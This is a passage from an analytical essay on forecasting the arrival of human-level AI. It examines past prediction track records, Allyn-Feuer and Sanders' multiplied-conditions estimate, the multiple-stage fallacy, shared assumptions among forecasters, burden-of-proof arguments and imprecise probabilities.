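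On either reading, the typical respondent was far more cautious than Good. When Grace wrote in 2015, nearly three quarters of the answers could still have turned out right. The 50-year answers pointed to 2022, so by a strict definition of human-level AI, only the most cautious 42 per cent of answers could still be right. If AI had reached human-level intelligence by early 2026, as argued in *Nature*, the 50-year answers were about four years off.

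Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of published forecasts, so the field's reputation for early over-optimism comes from a few prominent people. Muehlhauser adds that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. The familiar joke that researchers have always promised human-level AI in twenty years is therefore unfair to most of them.

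### The 2022 tournament's first results

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what AI systems then achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
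| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four mistakes are not independent, because all four results came from the rapid improvement of language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would probably have missed them all.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Forecasters evidently don't underestimate every new technology, so adding a standard correction to their figures would be a mistake.

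Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Medians of many forecasts were much more accurate, but they did not clearly beat the rule either. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events. Still, the result gives some support to forecasters who extrapolate.

### The Millennium Prize problems

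In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025, when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, another by 2040. The median expert said 60 per cent. A quarter of the experts said above 81 per cent, and a quarter said below 30.

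Less than a year after the report came out, OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution passed a check in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Then, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs.

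LEAP's question covers substantial help as well as outright solution, so on its wording either proof should resolve it about fourteen years before the deadline. Most of the experts correctly thought the event more likely than not, and only its timing surprised them. A 60 per cent chance spread evenly over fifteen years is about 6 per cent a year, and for the most doubtful quarter of the experts the yearly chance was less than 2.4 per cent. Two of the problems were solved in the first year or so.

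Forecasters on Metaculus were no better prepared. In November 2025 they gave a 38 per cent chance of yes to isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). In mid-2026 the median forecast on a stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the recent results may not settle it.

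In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They distinguished "grind", progress from steady work and money, from "insight", progress that depends on unexpected ideas. People predict grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. If human-level AI depends on insight, its date is equally hard to predict, and it could come much sooner or much later than forecasters think.

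### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI assessed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and found that the median forecasts of test scores were mostly close to the actual results.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
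|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
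| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

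People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the accurate test forecasts would "naively" suggest HLMI is on track for 2030, but two people can predict the same test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks the tests measure progress towards it. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to their views on threats to humanity by 2100.

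### Calibration, and why 2100 has to wait

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she rates 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose Dana gives an 80 per cent chance to each of ten unrelated events and only six happen. She looks overconfident, but a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about one time in eight. If only 60 of 100 such forecasts came true, bad luck would be a very poor explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than one time in 100,000.

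Nobody can have a track record on human-level AI by 2100, because the date is 74 years away and there is only one such event. Even in 2100, the outcome would be weak evidence of who had judged best. If human-level AI had arrived, that would favour a forecaster who had said 80 per cent over one who had said 60 per cent by only four to three.

Forecasts for nearer dates offer a partial test. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the experts gave 9 per cent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will only slightly favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance, compared with the experts' 91 per cent.

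Some forecasts are still unscored after their date has passed. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences, whose median forecast was that machines could do 40 per cent of all paid human tasks within five years. There is no agreed way to count those tasks, so nobody can say how close the forecast came. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes vague wording and missing data as common problems with old forecasts, and notes that a properly designed test of long-range forecasting takes at least ten years.

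### Forecasts over 25 years

Some of the best evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from questions that Philip Tetlock put to specialists and well-informed generalists in 1988 and 1997. They estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022.

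Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, calls it surprising that specialists could still tell likely from unlikely nuclear powers 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell faster as the forecast range grew on topics where expertise had not improved even short-range forecasts.

The results from Tetlock and colleagues show that forecasting over decades is sometimes possible, but they give only modest support to forecasts about AI. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes, and a specialist could compare dozens of countries, some of which already had nuclear weapons programmes. Human-level AI has no earlier cases to compare. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were small, their probability scale was flawed and people had too little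 time to think. The specialists' advantage also depended on how events turned out. It would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and a nuclear war would have erased it.

People tend to underestimate how quickly a constant yearly chance of an event adds up, so someone with a sensible view of the next few years could give too low a probability for 2100.

### Do early failures count against eventual arrival?

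When a forecast misses its date, that is evidence against the reasoning behind it. According to Muehlhauser, some early researchers believed that mastering chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the machine that beat the champion could do little else. People who treat success in mathematics or programming as almost the same as general intelligence may be repeating that mistake.

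As with the 70 failed years since 1956, a missed date raises the probability of never most for people who expected early success. Consider two people in 1965 who both put "never" at 10 per cent:

| | By 2000 | After 2000 | Never | Probability of never once 2000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 55% | 35% | 10% | 22% |
| Cautious researcher | 15% | 75% | 10% | 12% |

Michie's poll suggests that most researchers in the field were cautious, so the early failed forecasts are strong evidence against confidently predicting a date for human-level AI but weak evidence that it will never arrive.

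### Do recent underestimates justify more confidence?

Forecasters who keep underestimating AI have a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, which should raise their confidence that it will arrive by 2100. But they also have a reason to trust their own understanding less, which should lower that confidence.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually, and her median year is 2050, a wait of 24 years. If she trusts her estimate, she might give a two-in-three chance that the true wait is within a factor of two, or between 12 and 48 years. If she trusts it less, she might widen the range to a factor of three. The table uses a lognormal curve, on which waits of half and twice the estimate count as equally large errors.

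| Median year | By 2100, within a factor of two | By 2100, within a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 95% | 85% |
| 2042 | 99% | 92% |

If she reacts to the surprises only by moving her median to 2042, her forecast for 2100 rises from 95 to 99 per cent. If she also widens her range, it falls to 92 per cent instead.

The second response seems more reasonable. The 2022 forecasts of test scores were much too low, but those for 2025 were about right, so forecasters don't have a steady bias they could correct for. The recent record therefore supports earlier dates more than it supports greater confidence about 2100. It also gives forecasters no reason to be sure that human-level AI will ever arrive, and any chance that it won't would lower every figure in the table.

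## Multiplied conditions, shared assumptions and the burden of proof

Someone can forecast test scores well and still overlook how many conditions must be met before human-level AI exists. Researchers have to find the algorithms, the machines have to be affordable, factories have to make enough chips, and wars or bans must not stop the work. If there are ten such conditions, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is about 11 per cent.

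### Ten conditions for 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten such probabilities. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. Both worked on AI, Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI, so neither is hostile to the field. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of robot bodies, and that companies have already deployed at scale. HLMI is an easier target in one respect, because it only has to be feasible.

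Each percentage below assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
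| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The low figure for 2043 comes mostly from the five technical conditions at the top:

| Change to the 2043 column | Result |
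|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Remove the five derailments | 1.1% |
| Remove the five technical conditions | 38% |
| Raise each technical condition to 90%, keep the derailments | 22% |
| Raise each technical condition to 90%, remove the derailments | 59% |

The lowest probability, 16 per cent for running costs, depends on an estimate that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. By that measure, computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. Cotra used an estimate of 10^15, which is at least 100,000 times lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. Cotra's assumption for an artificial model, 10^16, is at the bottom edge of that range.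 If she is right, $25 may already buy enough computation, because a chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second rents for two dollars an hour, and $25 rents about a dozen of them for an hour. Raising this one probability to 90 per cent would raise the technical total from 1.1 to 6 per cent.

### When multiplication misleads

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but forecasters can easily put in the wrong numbers. Yudkowsky calls the usual result the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each. After Trump passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger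 than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the fifth should go up.

The same can happen with technical conditions. Suppose AI research turns out to be either tractable, with a probability of 30 per cent, or stubborn. Each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success if research is tractable and a 30 per cent chance if it is stubborn. Considered alone, every step has a 48 per cent chance. Each success, however, makes it more likely that research is tractable:

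| Step | Chance, considered alone | Chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 48% | 64% |
| 3 | 48% | 78% |
| 4 | 48% | 85% |
| 5 | 48% | 88% |
| All five | 2.5% | 18% |

Multiplying the middle column gives an answer seven times too low. To get the right answer, a forecaster must assign 88 per cent to a step that she would give 50 per cent if asked about it separately. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust that far, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. He adds that people favour middling probabilities, so listing more steps lowers the result. Five steps at 60 per cent give 8 per cent, and ten give 0.6 per cent.

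He also warns that people list steps as necessary when there is a way round them. If each of the five technical conditions had a 50 per cent chance of being avoidable if it failed, their combined probability would rise from 1.1 to 19 per cent.

Some people dispute that this is a fallacy. The worst example Yudkowsky gave was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone gave the method a bad name. A commenter who had taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. The fair test of a particular estimate is therefore to ask which of its numbers are wrong.

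Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and deny repeating it. Their conditions are broad enough to cover any algorithm, and the only technology they require is semiconductor chips. They also say that their figure for chip and power production would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the earlier conditions were met.

This defence works better for the algorithms than for the derailments. Much of their 30 per cent chance of derailment by war comes from the threat to Taiwan's chip factories. But that estimate assumes that chip production has already grown massively, in which case more of the factories would probably be outside Taiwan.

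Their list also contains five kinds of event that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a government race or AI's own contribution to research moves transformative AGI from after 2043 to before it. That alone raises the total from 0.4 to more than 5 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered such an acceleration and thought it unlikely. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1 per cent a year in the 1700s. Software for designing chips produced no visible jump in the number of transistors on a chip. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden leap, but AI could speed up research considerably without one. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which suggests that this speedup has started.

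### The same conditions in late 2026

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged the state of the algorithms by four tasks that AI had not mastered: walking, simulating a roundworm, driving and reading medical scans. The worm was a poor guide to what AI would be able to do, because AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis even though nobody has faithfully simulated the worm.

Their doubts about learning concerned feedback. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours because it could play 44 million games against itself, whereas the driverless-car company Waymo had spent 14 years collecting experience on real roads. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against a general version of this worry, because Astra usually needed fewer actions than a typical person to master an unfamiliar game. These results are much weaker evidence about work such as teaching children to swim, where feedback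 is slow and mistakes are dangerous.

The right-hand column below is one set of guesses at how someone who accepted the 2023 figures might revise them.

| Condition for 2043 | 2023 | Late 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 85% | Models finish programming tasks that take people a week |
| Learning | 40% | 75% | Fast learning in games, less evidence elsewhere |
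| Running costs | 16% | 50% | Capable models run on hardware far below the paper's estimate for a brain |
| Robots | 60% | 65% | Progress in software says little about robots |
| Chips and power | 46% | 70% | Computation in the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year |
| No derailment of any kind | 38% | 45% | None so far, and only 16 years remain |
| All of them | 0.4% | About 7% | |

None of the new figures exceeds 85 per cent, yet their product is about sixteen times the original 0.4 per cent. A long product is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction, so 0.4 per cent is not a precise estimate. But even the revised product is low, and the conditions remain a serious argument against confidence that machines will do nearly all work cheaply by 2043.

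### What changes by 2100

Extending the deadline to 2100 removes most of the difficulty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drop the learning condition because even an AGI invented in 2070 would have thirty years to train. They treat the growth of chip production as nearly certain, because doubting it would be as odd as arguing in 1880 that nobody could build enough cars for every household by the late twentieth century. Wars, pandemics and depressions would matter only if they ended AI development permanently or delayed it for most of the century.

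Their total of 41 per cent is still about half of LEAP's 80 per cent. Part of the gap comes from LEAP's definition of AGI, which doesn't require robots. Without the robot condition, their total is 45 per cent.

The rest comes mainly from running costs, algorithms and derailments. The 2100 column implies a 28 per cent chance that something derails AI for the rest of the century. That seems high for events that would have to stop every capable country for decades. A depression, for example, is given a 2 per cent chance of doing so, but it would have to last far longer than that of the 1930s, when people continued to invent things.

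| Assumptions for 2100 | If nothing derails AI | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 57% | 41% |
| Algorithms and running costs at 95% each | 80% | 58% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of derailment | 80% | 72% |

The same method can thus give less than 1 per cent for 2043 and more than 70 per cent for 2100. Anyone who wants to use it to dispute forecasts of human-level AI this century has to defend a high cost of computation or a high risk of lasting disruption, not just point to the number of conditions.

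### Do the forecasters share an assumption?

Agreement between forecasters justifies extra confidence only if they have different reasons for their forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders borrow an example from Philip Tetlock in which ten advisers each tell a president that a raid has a 70 per cent chance of success. If all ten have read the same file, he should believe 70 per cent. If one has satellite pictures, another has intercepted messages and a third has an informant, he should be far more confident than any of them.

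Suppose three groups each start at even odds that human-level AI will eventually be built and arrive at 80 per cent. If their evidence is entirely separate, someone who combines it should be 98 per cent confident. If they all relied on the same evidence, that person should stay at 80 per cent, and if that evidence is misleading, all three groups are wrong.

Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that forecasts of AI rest on a shared picture of history. They trace it to the "Singularitarians", who expected ever faster technological progress to transform humanity. The idea is older than computers. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

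Fisher and Severini's main example is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which rejects the Singularitarians' arguments and relies on surveys of experts instead. They reply that Singularitarian ideas were widespread among the respondents, and that the way the surveyors recruited them made this problem worse. They argue that using the surveys hides the influence of these ideas and makes the result look scientific.

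They infer this influence from the history of the field rather than measuring it. If they are right, people outside that culture should be less confident, but the evidence for that is weak. For 2100, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were only ten points below the experts, and the five Samotsvety members from outside effective altruism gave 86 per cent, more than the group as a whole. The professions on LEAP's panel have also mostly agreed.

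But these outsiders knew the insiders' reasoning from the same surveys and reports, and five people are too few to show much. The comparison also can't reveal an assumption that nearly everyone holds, such as that technology will keep advancing.

Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures, in which obstacles to innovation multiply faster than new ideas, at the same rate, or more slowly. They think anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue for exponential progress. That requirement is too strict for a forecast about 2100, because a constant annual chance of 2.2 per cent, with no acceleration, gives an 80 per cent chance by then.

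Stagnation would make human-level AI much less likely, though. Fisher and Severini cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If the annual chance of human-level AI started at 2.2 per cent and halved at that rate, the chance by 2100 would be 33 per cent and would hardly rise afterwards. So far in AI, growing budgets and better tools have more than made up for the decline in productivity. A forecaster who gives such stagnation a 20 per cent chance, and would otherwise put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at 80 per cent, should lower her forecast to about 71 per cent. Asking more people who assume that progress will continue would not lead her to make this correction.

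One of Fisher and Severini's own arguments gives a reason to expect AGI. They note that belief in AGI leads companies and governments to race for it, so if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because powerful competitors thought it was. Even a belief adopted for poor reasons can make a forecast of AGI more accurate if it directs hundreds of billions of dollars to building it.

### Who has to prove what?

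Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AGI to transform society face a "high argumentative burden". These people must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and that we could recognise it, that long-run patterns in history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable must be certain of all this, and Fisher and Severini compare that certainty to faith.

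The burden of proof is heaviest for people who call human-level AI "inevitable". Fisher and Severini call them "strong transformationalists" and contrast them with "weak" ones, who speak only of probability. Forecasters who say 80 per cent belong to the weak camp. They only have to assign each premise a reasonable probability, not establish it. Under the definitions forecasters use, they also don't have to settle whether a machine that does a lawyer's work is truly intelligent.

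Some sceptics demand stronger evidence because the claim seems so extraordinary. They commonly argue that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one, a point Cold Takes lists among its angles on the burden of proof. If civilisation lasts for 10,000 centuries, the chance that ours is the most important starts at 1 in 10,000. Raising it to 80 per cent would take evidence 40,000 times as likely if ours is the most important century as if it is not.

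Holden Karnofsky answered in an essay on the burden of proof (2021) that transformative AI within decades is "not as extraordinary a claim as one might think". Part of his case is that this century already stands out. He notes on his blog, Cold Takes, that the economy is growing at close to its fastest rate in history and can't keep doing so for another 10,000 years. At 2 per cent a year, output would multiply by 10^86 in that time, and our galaxy has at most about 10^70 atoms. If the most important century must be one of the hundred or fewer with such growth, the claim has a prior probability of at least 1 in 100, and the evidence needs to be only about 400 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

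This is a good reply to people who dismiss the subject as too strange to consider. It is not evidence that AI will arrive, since rapid growth could also end in stagnation or collapse, as Karnofsky says. A forecaster can also expect human-level AI by 2100 without believing that this is the most important century, so the burden of proof for that further claim falls on people who predict what AI will do to the world.

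Sceptics who confidently rule out AGI also need to justify their confidence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued this in reply to a physicist who had written that there was "no guarantee" AI would not stall for thirty years. Byrnes agreed, but called that the wrong threshold, since nobody would put a heater next to the curtains just because a fire isn't guaranteed. Dismissing AGI within thirty years requires being very confident that it won't come, and Byrnes asked what could justify confidence of 95 per cent or more when deep learning had been a backwater only thirteen years earlier. He himself expects AGI to take more than ten years and to come from a different kind of system from today's.

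His reply is even stronger for 2100. Someone who gives human-level AI a 5 per cent chance by then is 95 per cent sure that another 74 years of research will fail to produce it. She might defend that confidence with a proof of impossibility or strong evidence of stagnation, but not just by finding gaps in other people's arguments.

There is no neutral starting point that would show which side has the burden of proof, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrate. They list 22 ways the years to 2043 could go, two of which include transformative AGI. Treating all 22 as equally likely gives AGI a 9 per cent chance. But they admit that someone could just as well list 20 futures with AGI and two without it, and start from 91 per cent.

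### Forecasting without a precise probability

If the starting point is arbitrary, perhaps no single number is justified. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, a reasonable person's credence is a range of probabilities. For example, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The chance of drawing red is exactly one in three, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two in three. On this view, calling it one in three as well would be falsely precise.

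A forecaster who thinks this way applies Bayes's rule to every probability in her range. She might start with Davidson's figures for 2100, which ran from 5 to 35 per cent with 20 in the middle, and be unsure how strongly the evidence about AI itself favours arrival:

| Starting probability | Evidence favours arrival 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 91% |
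| 35% | 68% | 90% | 96% |

If she can't rule out any cell, her credence runs from 17 to 96 per cent, which is honest but nearly useless for planning. A range can also be too wide for evidence to narrow. If she starts by allowing every probability between 0 and 100 per cent, her range will still be 0 to 100 after any amount of ordinary evidence.

Using a range of probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone puts the probability of human-level AI by 2100 at 30 to 80 per cent. One bet pays her heirs $15 if it arrives and costs them $10 if it doesn't. Another costs them $10 if it arrives and pays $15 if it doesn't. Each bet loses money on average for some probability in her range, so a cautious rule lets her refuse both. But together they would pay $5 whether or not human-level AI arrives. Defenders of ranges answer that she should judge the bets as a package, which works if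 she knows that both are on offer.

People who set budgets or write laws have to act as if some probability were roughly right, so a central figure is useful to them even if they doubt it is exact. The forecaster in the table could report "about 80 per cent", rounded because her evidence doesn't distinguish 80 from 81. She should add that the figure falls to 50 if current AI is weaker evidence than she thinks, and to 46 if she was wrong to start at 20 per cent. She should also give her definition of human-level AI, say whether she has allowed for wars and bans, and state separately how likely she thinks it is that human-level AI never arrives.

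Other people can also use the range to judge how easily she should change her mind. A forecaster who says 80 per cent but could defend anything from 50 to 90 should lower her estimate a lot if progress stalls for ten years. If she could defend only 75 to 85, she is claiming to know much more and has more to justify.
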